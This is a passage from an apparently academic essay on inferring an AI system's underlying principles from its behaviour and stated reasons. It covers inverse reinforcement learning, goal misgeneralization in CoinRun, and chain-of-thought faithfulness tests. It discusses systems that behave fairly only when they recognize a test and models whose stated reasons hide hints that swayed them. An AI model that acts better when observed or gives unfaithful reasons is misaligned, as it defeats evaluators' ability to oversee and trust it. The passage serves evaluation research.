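Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people often explain their own behavior without observing its cause. They draw on shared ideas about what usually causes such behavior, as an outsider would, and are right when those ideas happen to fit. None of the shoppers had anything shameful to hide, so neither Kant's self-love nor Ware's self-deception explains their mistake. This suggests that opacity extends well beyond moral motives. *Three aspects of the self-opacity of the empirical subject in Kant* (2009) attributes to Kant the similarly broad claim that people cannot account for much of their everyday thought and action.

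Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues went further in 2005, in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. In three of the trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed about 13 percent of the swaps immediately, and no more than 26 percent even when later reports of suspicion were counted. In the other swapped trials, they gave reasons for a choice they had not made, and some mentioned features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. This effect is called choice blindness.

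Later studies extended the finding to moral opinions. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall and colleagues gave participants a survey of moral statements and secretly reversed two of the statements after they had marked their agreement. When participants discussed their answers, 69 percent missed at least one reversal, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had marked minutes earlier.

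Other researchers dispute how much these findings show. In their 2014 critical review, *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, Ben Newell and David Shanks point out that the shoppers may not have acted on position. A shopper who inspects the stockings from left to right, and switches whenever the next pair seems no worse, will often end up choosing a pair on the right, yet she can truthfully say that position was not her reason. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the choice-blindness procedure in 2013, but for some choices an interviewer helped the participants describe in detail how they had chosen. With this help, they detected 80 percent of the swaps. The evidence therefore supports the limited conclusion that people's unaided explanations can be sincere, fluent and wrong, but that careful questioning can improve them. Language models also sometimes give reasons that did not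 produce their answers, so an evaluator should not expect a model's explanations to be reliable merely because they are fluent.

### How much confidence is enough

If people cannot be certain of their own maxims, it would be unreasonable to demand certainty about a machine's. In *Concerning the Conflict of the Good with the Evil Principle*, Kant says that we can still infer a person's disposition from outward conduct, though not with strict certainty.

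Probability explains why an inference from conduct to maxim can be strong in one case and worthless in another. Let A and B be two candidate maxims and E the observed conduct. The odds of A over B after the observation are the earlier odds multiplied by P(E | A) / P(E | B), the probability of the conduct under A divided by its probability under B. If B is simply "whatever form of self-love would have led to exactly this conduct", the ratio is 1 for every possible observation, and no amount of evidence changes the odds. Kant's covert self-love is an alternative of this kind, so even the greatest sacrifice cannot rule it out.

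An evaluator usually has a more specific rival hypothesis. Suppose a pricing system acting on the reputation maxim would charge an untraceable customer fairly 20% of the time, because it sometimes misjudges the risk, while an honest system would do so 95% of the time. One fair sale then multiplies the odds of honesty by 0.95 / 0.2, or 4.75, and three independent ones multiply them by about 107. Three runs of almost the same prompt may not be independent, because they may all produce the same price for the same irrelevant reason.

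The standard of proof should therefore be comparative. The evaluator states which candidate maxims have not been ruled out, how strongly the evidence favors one of them, and what conduct would count against it. The margin she needs depends on how people will use her answer. A tenfold advantage may be enough for choosing the next experiment, but it is too little for letting a system set prices that nobody will check.

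### A hidden maxim and an absent one

The fact that we attribute maxims to people without being able to see them does not justify doing the same for a network. Kant claims that a person acts on a maxim whose ground or purity she cannot make out, but his reasons for thinking that there is a maxim come separately, from his account of free agency. Because of this opacity, she may be mistaken about which maxim it is. Opacity does not support the assumption that there is one, which is exactly what is in dispute for a network.

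Choice blindness provides a human example of the difference. Suppose a participant says she chose a face for its earrings, but the face she actually chose had none. She never chose the face with earrings, so more searching will not uncover her reason for choosing it. She may have had some other reason for her actual choice, and that reason could be hidden.

Kant even allows a presumption in a person's favor. He says that when a teacher's life is faultless and nothing is known against him, it is only right to ascribe his conduct to a pure disposition. But Kant is speaking of a human being, who has a duty to have such a disposition. A pricing system's faultless record justifies some trust in its prices, but not the presumption that a disposition of any kind lies behind them.

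For an interpretationist, a network's maxim can be hidden only in conduct that nobody has yet seen, while for a realist it can be hidden in activations that nobody has yet learned to read. Either may search thoroughly and find no maxim. If an evaluator treats every failed search as proof that the maxim is well hidden, nothing can refute her attribution, just as nothing can refute the suspicion that someone acted from covert self-love.

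She can avoid this by estimating the two uncertainties separately. Suppose she is 90 percent confident that, if the system acts on a maxim at all, the maxim is honesty, but only 50 percent confident that it acts on one. Her confidence that it acts on honesty is then 0.9 × 0.5, or 45 percent. Further cases of fair prices for untraceable customers may raise the first figure to 99 percent, but if the second stays at 50 percent, her confidence that the system acts on honesty rises only to 49.5 percent.

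## Narrowing the candidate maxims by behavior

An evaluator who wants to know which maxim a system acts on, if any, usually starts with its behavior, because that is the easiest evidence to collect. Behavior can rule out many candidate maxims, but it always leaves several incompatible ones that fit the evidence, a problem called underdetermination. More observations can't fully solve it, because some rivals would remain even if the evaluator knew exactly what the system would do in every circumstance.

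### Rewards that fit the same behavior

Machine-learning researchers have studied a simpler version of the problem, called inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward, a number for each situation, and looks for a policy that collects as much of it as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the policy and looks for the reward. The reward specifies what the agent is trying to bring about, so it serves as an end, though it is not a maxim. If behavior cannot determine the reward, it is unlikely to determine the maxim.

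Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem formally in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) and identified its main difficulty, which is that many rewards make the same policy optimal. Their basic theorem concerns an agent that moves between a finite number of states. Let *r* list the reward in each state, and let γ, a number between 0 and 1, be the discount factor, which makes a reward count for less the later it comes. Let *P*<sub>a</sub> be the table of probabilities of moving from one state to another under action *a*, and *P*<sub>π</sub> the same table for an agent that follows policy π. Then π is optimal exactly when, for every action *a*,

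(*P*<sub>π</sub> − *P*<sub>a</sub>)(*I* − γ*P*<sub>π</sub>)<sup>−1</sup>*r* ≥ 0.

The term (*I* − γ*P*<sub>π</sub>)<sup>−1</sup>*r* gives the value of each state, the discounted reward the agent can expect from there on if it follows π. The inequality requires that switching to another action for one step never lead, on average, to states of higher value. If *r* is zero everywhere, every value is zero, so the inequality holds for any policy and every policy is optimal.

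Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this kind of ambiguity from one that is easier to resolve. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, never changes what an agent does, so no experiment can detect such changes. Nor can any experiment exclude the zero reward. But two rewards can lead to the same behavior in one environment and different behavior in another, as concern for honesty and concern for reputation do. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can freely choose how actions lead to new states needs only a small number of environments to remove this second ambiguity, provided the agent behaves optimally in all of them.

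If an agent to whom nothing matters sets prices at random, the zero reward allows the observed conduct but doesn't predict it, because a random pricer would almost never charge the fair price 1,000 times in a row. That is a reason to dismiss the zero reward as a technicality, but it doesn't apply to another kind of indifferent agent, one that doesn't choose at random.

### The merchant who always fails

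*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops the assumption that the agent is good at getting what it wants. It describes an agent by a reward *r* and a planner *p* that turns the reward into a policy. An observer sees only the policy, *p*(*r*), and has to work out both the reward and the planner from it.

Suppose a merchant charges every customer the fair price. He may value fair prices and choose whatever serves his values best. Or he may hate fair prices and have a planner that always chooses what serves his values worst. Or he may value nothing and have a planner that produces the fair price no matter what he values. Let *r*<sub>π</sub> be 1 for the action that policy π takes in a given state and 0 for every other action. The policy then fits a planner that maximizes *r*<sub>π</sub>, a planner that minimizes −*r*<sub>π</sub>,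 and a planner that ignores its reward and outputs π. All three predict every sale perfectly, so watching the merchant for longer, or in more varied circumstances, cannot rule out any of them.

Preferring simpler hypotheses does little to narrow the candidates, even though the hypothesis that a merchant hates fairness and always fails seems needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward together. Any pair that fits the policy can be run to produce it, and a few more lines of code turn the policy into any of the three pairs above, so each of the three is nearly as simple as the simplest pair that fits. Reversing both the planner and the reward also takes only a few more lines, so a sensible account of someone's values is never much simpler than its exact opposite.

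Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible account is usually more complex than the degenerate ones, in which case a preference for simplicity would favor the wrong answer. Their arguments for this concern the intricacy of human biases, so the conjecture may not hold for a pricing program. Their proved result still shows that an observer needs assumptions she did not get from observation, which they call normative assumptions. Lewis's principles of rationalization and charity are assumptions of this kind, and they exclude the merchant who always fails.

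They do less to exclude the indifferent rule-follower when the agent is a network. A human merchant who charged fair prices all his life and cared about nothing would be very strange, but a network could plausibly learn to output a certain price without having any end in doing so. An evaluator should therefore include a rule with no end attached among her candidate maxims.

### What observation in other circumstances can settle

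An observer can recover much more by assuming something about how the agent chooses. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) assume that the agent has some chance of taking every action, and that this chance grows exponentially with the action's value. Even then, observing the agent in a single environment leaves one number per state undetermined, because the observer can't tell how much of an action's value is immediate reward and how much comes later. She can recover the reward up to a constant if she sees the agent act under two known discount factors or in sufficiently different environments.

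A small example shows why the discount factor matters. Suppose overcharging brings a merchant 2 coins now. A reputation merchant, who cares only about business, expects it to cost him 10 coins at the next step. An honest merchant ignores future business but values dealing fairly at 9 coins. With γ = 0.9, the reputation merchant prefers the fair price by 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7, and the honest merchant prefers it by 9 − 2 = 7, so on this model they charge it equally often. With γ = 0.1, the honest merchant's margin is still 7, but the reputation merchant's is 0.1 × 10 − 2 = −1, so he now tends to overcharge. Few evaluators could adjust a trained system's discount factor in this way, but they can tell it that the shop is closing for good tonight, which leaves no future business to protect.

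*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a matrix-rank test for whether a set of observed agents is enough to determine the reward up to a constant. But the observer also has to get the discount factors right. In a toy problem with two observed agents, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) found that for any assumed discount factors, some reward reproduced both agents' behavior. About 40 percent of these rewards generalized poorly to new tasks.

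More generally, Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that every inverse reinforcement learning method relies on a model of how an agent's reward leads to its behavior, and that no realistic model will be free of error. A slightly wrong model may give a slightly wrong reward or a badly wrong one, and they derive the exact conditions under which the standard models tolerate error. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) applies inverse reinforcement learning to language models and infers a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single best guess, so users can at least see from a wide distribution that the evidence leaves the reward uncertain.

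In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an agent does what is best according to its own model of the world, and ask what its past behavior implies about its decisions in new circumstances. In their example, a medical system chooses between two treatments, and observers know exactly how often each one works. The system then has to treat patients who take another drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. They construct two world models that agree on everything observed so far, but under one, the first treatment is better for these patients, and under the other, the second is. Observing the system in more environments narrows the possibilities and sometimes rules out a decision. But if the system learns only that its circumstances have changed, and not how, its past behavior doesn't rule out any decision.

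They also prove that watching a system's decisions in one environment cannot show whether it intends to be fair. In their sense, a system "intends" to be fair if, on its own model of the world, a person's belonging to another group would have made no difference to the expected utility of its decision. If that utility runs from 0 to 1 and averages 0.7 for the group in question, the difference could be anything from −0.7 to 0.3. Such a range always includes zero, so the observed behavior cannot show that the system intends to be unfair. The range is also always one unit wide, so the behavior cannot show that the system is close to fair. This result concerns what the system believes, which is only part of acting from fairness. An evaluator who varies the customers' group herself may be able to learn more.

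### Agents that ran past the coin

Even the people who chose a system's reward can be wrong about what it learned to pursue. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave an early demonstration with small networks that played the video game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only thing that earns a reward. During training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still dodged the obstacles competently but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in new circumstances but pursues a goal other than the one its training rewarded.

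In every training level, getting the coin, moving right and reaching the wall had required the same behavior. Moving the coin provided evidence against the first goal but didn't distinguish between the other two, so the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall. An agent that was heading for the wall should have stopped there or come back to it. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. In a clean counterfactual test like this one, researchers change a circumstance so that the candidate goals would lead to different behavior, then observe what the system does. The test still doesn't show that moving right was the goal, since getting as far as possible from the starting point would also explain the result.

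In a later experiment in *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way got the relocated coin in 59.13 percent of levels. This doesn't show that it was after the coin more often than not, because an agent can run into the coin by accident on its way to the right, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent. The 3.63-point difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

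Training on cases where the goals called for different behavior helped. In the experiments by Langosco and colleagues, placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels greatly improved the result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20 percent of a level learned to get it wherever it was. An evaluator who knows which circumstances always occurred together in training therefore knows where to look for candidate maxims that nobody has yet distinguished.

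### A "Kantian" car

CoinRun's agents were small, and their behavior was not described in moral terms. *The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, August 2026) applies moral terms to a driving network. The researchers trained the network to choose between holding course, swerving left and swerving right when braking can no longer prevent a collision. They wrote 200 scenarios and a codebook that determined the correct action in each according to two moral theories. The utilitarian action was the one that injured the fewest pedestrians. In all 200 scenarios, the Kantian action was to hold course.

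The network trained on the Kantian labels reliably held its course. Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge that a policy that ignored its input would do the same, so the result is not evidence that the network learned Kantian reasoning. They use the result only to check that their training procedure works.

A more interesting candidate would be a maxim of never steering into one person in order to spare others. Mbrice and colleagues define a similar penalty, off by default, which applies only to swerves that hit somebody. To distinguish this maxim from the bare rule "hold course", one could take a scenario with people ahead and empty the lane to the left. A driver who only refuses to steer into people has no reason to stay in his lane, so if the network stayed anyway, that would favor the bare rule. The bare rule specifies an act but no end, so it contains very little to which the universal law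 test can be applied.

The results for the study's utilitarian network need similar caution. When the network learned from two human raters' preferences, it chose the correct action in only 42.5 percent of the test scenarios, compared with a peak of 90.3 percent when the researchers removed the raters' feedback. Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice and disliked active intervention, and that the network learned this from them. But the network often swerved right and never swerved left, which was the correct action in exactly half of the scenarios. A dislike of intervention should have discouraged swerving in either direction. The rule "never swerve left" explains many of the same errors without any moral content, and the paper reports that the model of the raters' preferences had overfitted to noise. Self-sacrifice is still a possible explanation, but the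 study did not test it against this rule.

### How to test rival maxims

Before she runs any tests, the evaluator should write down the rival candidates and how often each one predicts each outcome will occur. If she waits until she has the results, she can always adjust a candidate to fit them. For the online shop's pricing system, suppose her candidates are honesty (H), concern for the shop's reputation (R) and a rule of charging the list price (L). She then looks for circumstances in which their predictions differ.

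| Circumstances | H | R | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sale | Fair price | Fair price | Fair price |
| The customer could never complain or come back | Fair price | Inflated price | Fair price |
| The customer could complain, but the list price is double the fair price by mistake | Fair price | Fair price | Inflated price |

Ordinary sales don't help distinguish H from R. If both predict a fair price 95 percent of the time, a fair price multiplies the odds between them by 0.95 / 0.95, and an unfair price multiplies the odds by 0.05 / 0.05. Both ratios equal 1, so the odds after 1,000 sales are the same as they were at the start.

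In the other two rows, the evaluator changes one circumstance and keeps the rest of the sale the same. It is easy to change more than one by accident. If she makes a customer untraceable by describing him as a rich tourist who flies home tonight, she has also changed his wealth and where he comes from, and the system may be responding to either. She should instead use pairs of sales with the same customer and the same item, in which only his ability to complain differs. She should also include some changes that ought to make no difference under any candidate maxim, such as the customer's height in Mandle's example of the merchant and the child. If the price changes with those, something not on her list is influencing it.

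Then she repeats the test, because the system may choose its prices partly at random and any single sale may have some peculiarity she overlooked. The repetitions should differ in items, customers and wording to make them as independent as possible.

### Counting the evidence

Suppose the evaluator runs 20 sales in which the shop's reputation cannot suffer. She has written down beforehand that H predicts a fair price in 95 percent of such sales and R in 10 percent. The system charges the fair price in 14 of the 20 sales and an inflated price in 6.

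Each fair price multiplies the odds of H over R by 0.95 / 0.10, or 9.5. Each inflated price multiplies them by 0.05 / 0.90, or 1/18. The total is 9.5<sup>14</sup> / 18<sup>6</sup>, or about 1.4 million to one in favor of honesty. If she stopped here, she would report that the system is honest.

But H predicted about 19 fair prices out of 20, and the probability of 14 or fewer under H is only about 1 in 3,000. Neither maxim fits the results, and honesty beat reputation only because reputation did far worse. The evaluator can see this by comparing H with a bare statement of frequency, "the price is fair 70 percent of the time", which mentions no end or reason. The probability of the results under this statement, divided by their probability under H, is (0.7 / 0.95)<sup>14</sup> × (0.3 / 0.05)<sup>6</sup>, or about 650.

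The evaluator chose the figure of 70 percent after seeing the results, which gives it an unfair advantage over H. If she instead gives equal weight to every possible frequency from 0 to 100 percent and averages over them, the results still favor an unknown frequency over H by about 160 to one. H would do much better if she could revise it after seeing the results. If she had predicted that an honest system charges fairly 80 percent of the time, the 70 percent frequency would lead by less than two to one. Writing the predictions down first prevents her from choosing 80 percent because it helps the hypothesis she prefers.

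Relative and absolute fit also require different amounts of evidence. Three fair prices in three sales would have favored H over R by 857 to one, but they would barely have helped her tell whether the true rate was 95 percent or 70 percent.

Langosco and colleagues build a comparison of this kind into their definition of goal misgeneralization. The agent's path must be more probable if the agent is pursuing some goal than if it is a "device", a policy that isn't aimed at anything. In a small grid maze, their method assigned a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to a policy that walked to the goal's former location, and 0.0674 to one that got stuck when the researchers moved its starting point. The method requires summing probabilities over all the goals and devices considered, which soon becomes infeasible in larger environments, so evaluators will usually have to settle for a few well-chosen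 bare rules.

A poor fit also helps the evaluator decide what to look for. The bare frequency predicts the results better than honesty does, but it doesn't explain why these six customers paid more. The evaluator next looks for something the six sales have in common, which in this example turns out to be the wording of the request.

### When the system may recognize the test

All of this assumes that the system treats a test sale as it would a real one. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) considers systems that may not. He lets the policy, π(*a* | *h*, *z*), depend on a signal *z* as well as on what has happened so far, *h*, and requires only that *z* carry some information about whether a test is under way. The signal could be as subtle as a turn of phrase that is more common in tests than in real use. He proves that, if policies can depend on such a signal,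 a finite set of behavioral tests cannot identify the principle behind a system's conduct, only a class of policies that behave alike under those tests and may differ elsewhere.

Any finite test leaves some cases untried, so part of this problem would remain even if the system could not recognize tests. Recognition makes the problem worse because it also affects the cases that are tried. Prices in the test are then no longer a sample of the prices that real customers will pay. This can happen without any intent to deceive. Santos-Grueiro points out that a policy may depend on signs of testing merely because its training left it fragile, and that within the test such a policy looks the same as one that behaves well only when observed.

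The objection is especially serious for the reputation maxim, because being caught cheating by an evaluator damages a reputation, so reputation can suffer in a sale that looks like a test. Suppose a system that acts on R charges fairly 95 percent of the time when it takes itself to be observed and 10 percent otherwise. If signs of testing lead it to treat 70 percent of the 20 sales as observed, it will charge the fair price at a rate of 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.10, or 69.5 percent. That fits 14 out of 20 as well as the bare frequency does. The odds of 1.4 million to one were calculated for a reputation system that takes every description of an untraceable customer at face value, so they don't count against this one.

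This revised candidate came after the results, so it has no support yet, but the evaluator can test it like any other. She keeps the customer's circumstances fixed and varies the signs of testing, for example by making some requests look like a benchmark and others like routine traffic. If prices are fairer in the sales that look like tests, recognition of the tests is probably part of the explanation. She can also make the tests harder to recognize by taking real requests from the shop's records and changing only the line that determines whether the customer can complain. Real sales to customers who could not complain are better still, if the shop has enough of them and she can work out what the fair prices were.

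These measures rule out particular versions of the hypothesis, such as that the system reacts to tidy formatting or invented names. They cannot rule out that it reacts to some sign she hasn't thought of. Santos-Grueiro concludes that removing the ambiguity would require evidence beyond the system's inputs and outputs. Behavioral tests still narrow down what a system does in the circumstances they cover.

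## Testing the reasons a model gives

A customer who can't tell from a merchant's prices why he charges them can ask him. An evaluator can also ask a language model for its reasons, and many models write them out unprompted. The same policy produces the model's reasons and its prices, so signs of testing may affect both in the same way. But a stated reason can point to one candidate maxim among several that fit the same sales, because it specifies a circumstance, an end or a principle, which a price does not. Its value as evidence depends on its faithfulness, the degree to which it identifies what produced the answer.

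### Three kinds of stated reason

| Stated reason | Example | It is faithful if |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, before the answer | "He can't complain later, so I should take care to charge him fairly" | The answer depends on the considerations in the text, and the text omits none that made a difference |
| Explanation on request, after the answer | "I charged 10 coins because the lamp is worth 10 coins" | The answer would have been different without the factor it names |
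| General account of principles | "I charge everyone a fair price" | The factors it names have the weight it gives them across the system's choices |

Unlike a chain of thought, an explanation given after the answer cannot have helped produce that answer. To write it, the model may draw on whatever produced the answer, or it may infer a likely reason from the text of the conversation, as an outsider would. A model's general account of how it chooses looks most like a maxim, but it covers many choices, so no single choice can confirm it.

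*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) reports how five models judged the standard trolley case, in which pulling a lever diverts a trolley from five workers to one, and which ethical framework each model named for its verdict. All five found pulling the lever permissible and labeled their framework utilitarian. The label may establish little, because textbooks discuss this case in exactly those terms and a model could produce both the verdict and the label from memory. To test whether the verdict depended on the numbers, an evaluator has to change them, for example by putting one worker on each track.

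### Planting a hint

The most common way to test a chain of thought is to add something to the prompt that may influence the model's answer, then check whether the chain of thought mentions it. Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added misleading features to prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the correct answers or an answer credited to an authority. These features changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought never mentioned them.

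In his own study, Young gave 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights 498 multiple-choice questions, from school subjects to graduate science. Each model answered each question first without a hint, then with a hint pointing to a randomly chosen wrong option. If the answer changed to that option, Young counted the hint as an influence and checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged it. With six kinds of hint, the study took 41,832 runs and produced 10,276 influenced answers.

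Yanda Chen and colleagues' 2025 paper, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, had used the same six kinds of hint. Young reports that it found acknowledgment of the hint in only 25 percent of influenced answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent from DeepSeek-R1. His own rates ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and his overall rate was 69.7 percent. For DeepSeek-R1 he found 74.8 percent, almost twice the earlier figure. To explain the difference, he suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since the earlier study, and that his standard for acknowledgment was looser.

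The standard used to classify answers matters a great deal. Young classified every answer influenced by a hint in two ways. In the first, any phrase typical of the hint, such as "the professor believes", was enough, and only unclear cases went to a panel of language models. In the second, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint to reach its answer.

| Hint | Acknowledged, by phrases and panel | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 |
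|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| A data tag lists this as the answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorized access | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The professor's row has the widest gap. Nearly every influenced chain of thought seems to have mentioned the professor, but in almost half of them Claude did not find that the reasoning relied on his opinion. Similarly, a merchant who says "people do talk, of course, but the lamp is simply worth 10 coins" has mentioned his reputation without giving it as his reason. An evaluator therefore needs to check how a factor is used in the reasoning, as well as whether it appears.

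She also needs to read both the chain of thought and the final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) searched each separately for words connected with the hint. Among 10,506 answers that followed a misleading hint, 55.4 percent had such words only in the chain of thought, 32.4 percent in both places, 0.5 percent only in the final answer, and 11.8 percent in neither. GPT-OSS-120B used such words in 93 percent of its chains of thought and in none of its 819 final answers.

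These figures are rough because the search words include "consistent", "pattern" and "evaluation", which could easily appear in reasoning unrelated to the hint. Also, nobody asked the models why they had chosen their answers, so a short final answer that leaves out the hint isn't a false explanation. But an evaluator who sees only the final answer would miss more than half of the acknowledgments Young's search found.

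### Altering the reasoning

A chain of thought can mention every influence on a model's answer without affecting that answer itself. Researchers test for an effect by changing the text and letting the model continue from it. Lanham, Chen and colleagues did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), using a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions.

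In one test, researchers cut off each chain of thought after each sentence in turn and asked the model for an answer at each point. If the model already gives its final answer after one sentence, the later sentences probably didn't produce it. The chain of thought changed the answer less than 10 percent of the time on three sets of fairly easy science questions, and more than 60 percent of the time on algebra problems.

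The researchers also inserted mistakes into the model's written reasoning. In one problem, 30 percent of a population own a television, and 24 percent of those own at least four. The model originally multiplied the two figures and correctly got 7.2 percent. When they changed 24 to 20 in the reasoning, the model continued from the error and got 6 percent. That figure was not among the options, and the model chose 4.67 percent instead of 7.2. In this case the answer depended on the written calculation.

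The remaining tests checked whether the chain of thought helped for reasons other than what it said. Replacing it with rows of dots gave no gain in accuracy, so the extra computing time alone didn't explain why reasoning helped. Paraphrasing the chain of thought made almost no difference, so the model was probably not relying on information hidden in the wording. Lanham and colleagues also found that, on seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the answers of a model with 13 billion weights more often than those of the larger model. A more capable model may not need the text to answer an easy question. The same methods can be used on current models, but the percentages can't be carried over because the models tested are old.

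Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure the effect of each step of the reasoning more finely. Let *V*(*s*) be the probability that the model ends with its original answer if it continues from the text *s*. The importance of a step *a* is then the change it makes:

*A*(*s*, *a*) = *V*(*s* followed by *a*) − *V*(*s*).

They estimate each *V* by running the model 50 times from the same point. In a geometry problem, two steps both began by suggesting there might be a mistake. The first left the probability unchanged, while the second raised it from about 52 to 94 percent because it led the model to find a sign error.

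Du and colleagues then tested whether other language models could pick out the important steps by reading the text. The best scored only about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Models trained for the task reached roughly half of that maximum on responses that ended in a wrong answer, but only 10 to 20 percent on responses that ended in a right one. So an evaluator who reads "he could never complain, so I must be fair" can't tell from the sentence whether it affected the price. To find out, she can stop the reasoning just before the sentence and have the model finish it 50 times, then do the same from just after the sentence. If the share of fair prices rises from 60 to 95 percent, the sentence made a difference of 35 percentage points.

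They also applied the measure to 100 moral cases that asked whether the writer of an anecdote was in the wrong. In each case, a large majority of readers had blamed the writer, and the researchers added a cue suggesting that the writer was not to blame. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, judged the writer not to blame 37 percent of the time without the cue and 95 percent of the time with it. The share of responses containing at least one step that changed the probability of the verdict by more than 10 points was 58 percent without the cue and 15 percent with it.

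The cue had apparently settled most verdicts before the reasoning began. The model may still have relied on its reasoning, because *V* counts every way the model might continue. If all 50 continuations reason to the same verdict, *V* is 1 from the start, even though each verdict may depend on the argument before it. Du and colleagues make a similar point about logic problems, where a necessary step can have zero importance because the model would always have found it. The measure shows which steps changed the outcome, but an evaluator still needs tests like those of Lanham and colleagues to check whether the answer depends on the text at all.

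### Reasons before and after a moral decision

Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, asked models either to reason before making a decision or to decide first and then give their reasons, and compared the reasons they wrote. They used 640 versions of a case in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups, varying the size of the groups and the people's age, sex, fitness and social status. Another language model sorted the reasons into 16 types, eight of them consequentialist, such as saving the most lives or the most future contributions to society, and eight deontological (based on duties or rules), such as treating everyone equally or protecting the vulnerable.

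Samway and colleagues found that reasons written after a decision appealed to consequences more often (about 62 percent) than reasons written before it (about 53 percent). They summarize their results by saying that chains of thought favor deontological reasons, but on average across all models, slightly more of the reasons in the chains of thought were consequentialist.

Whether models gave their reasons before or after deciding affected their decisions as well as their reasons. On a scale from 0 (always saving the smaller group) to 1 (always saving the larger), models that reasoned first scored 0.79 and models that decided first scored 0.64. The two sets of reasons therefore explain partly different choices, and some of the difference between them may be accurate, so that difference alone doesn't show that the later reasons are rationalizations. Comparing models with one another gives better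 evidence. How often a model gave a certain type of reason predicted how often it saved the larger group much better when the reasons came first. Samway and colleagues take this as a sign that the earlier reasons are more faithful, but note that it doesn't establish what caused the decisions.

The study doesn't show that models act on duty or on consequences. Every model gave more deontological reasons when the groups were the same size and more consequentialist reasons when the sizes differed. The models could be switching principles, but a single principle of saving the larger group if there is one, and otherwise treating everyone as equals, would produce the same pattern. The label "deontological" is also too broad to identify a maxim, since a person may protect vulnerable people out of duty, out of pity or to win praise.

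### Changing the factor named as decisive

An evaluator can test an explanation that comes after the answer by treating it as a prediction. If the system writes that it charged a customer more because the shop's stock was low, it should charge less when stock is plentiful and everything else stays the same. Cutting the explanation short can't test it, because the system has already given its answer.

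In the earlier example of 20 sales, the six customers who paid an inflated price had all worded their requests in a similar way. Suppose the system gives low stock as its reason for each inflated price. The evaluator reruns the six sales with full stock, and the prices stay high. She then restores the low stock and changes only the wording, and the prices fall. The stated reason was wrong, because the prices depended on the wording, which none of the explanations mentioned.

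Researchers also run this test in the other direction. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) describes methods that insert words into a prompt until the answer changes, then check whether the explanation reflects the insertion. These methods detect influences that the explanation leaves out. An evaluator who wants to use a stated reason as evidence for a maxim first needs to check that the reason isn't false, which the test that starts from the factor the model names can do.

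A failed prediction doesn't always refute the explanation. A merchant may have two reasons for charging a fair price, each sufficient on its own, so removing one leaves the price unchanged. An evaluator who suspects this can remove each factor separately and then both together. If a prediction succeeds and the price falls when the shelves are full, she learns that stock affects the price, but not yet what end the system serves by raising prices when stock is low.

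### What silence about an influence shows

Zaman and Srivastava object to calling a chain of thought unfaithful just because it leaves out a hint. A model performs a vast number of operations at once, and a few paragraphs can't report them all. A chain of thought can be incomplete and still correctly describe the part it covers. They support this with three experiments, mostly on small models.

In the first, they applied other tests to chains of thought that had failed the hint test. When they replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20 percent of cases in many settings, and in up to 60 percent for one model. The reasoning therefore affected those answers, even though it didn't mention the hint.

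In the second, they ran the same question many times and checked whether any of the chains of thought mentioned the hint. With 16 attempts, one model mentioned a professor's opinion at least once for close to 90 percent of questions. Zaman and Srivastava interpret the rise with repeated attempts as a sign of incomplete reporting. But if a model mentions the hint in 13 percent of its runs, the probability of at least one mention in 16 is 1 − 0.87<sup>16</sup>, or about 89 percent. Such a model would mention the hint in only about two of the 16 runs, so its stated reasons would still be unreliable. Also, only 36 percent of the mentions reported by the language model used to detect them were real, and repeated attempts make at least one false detection more likely.

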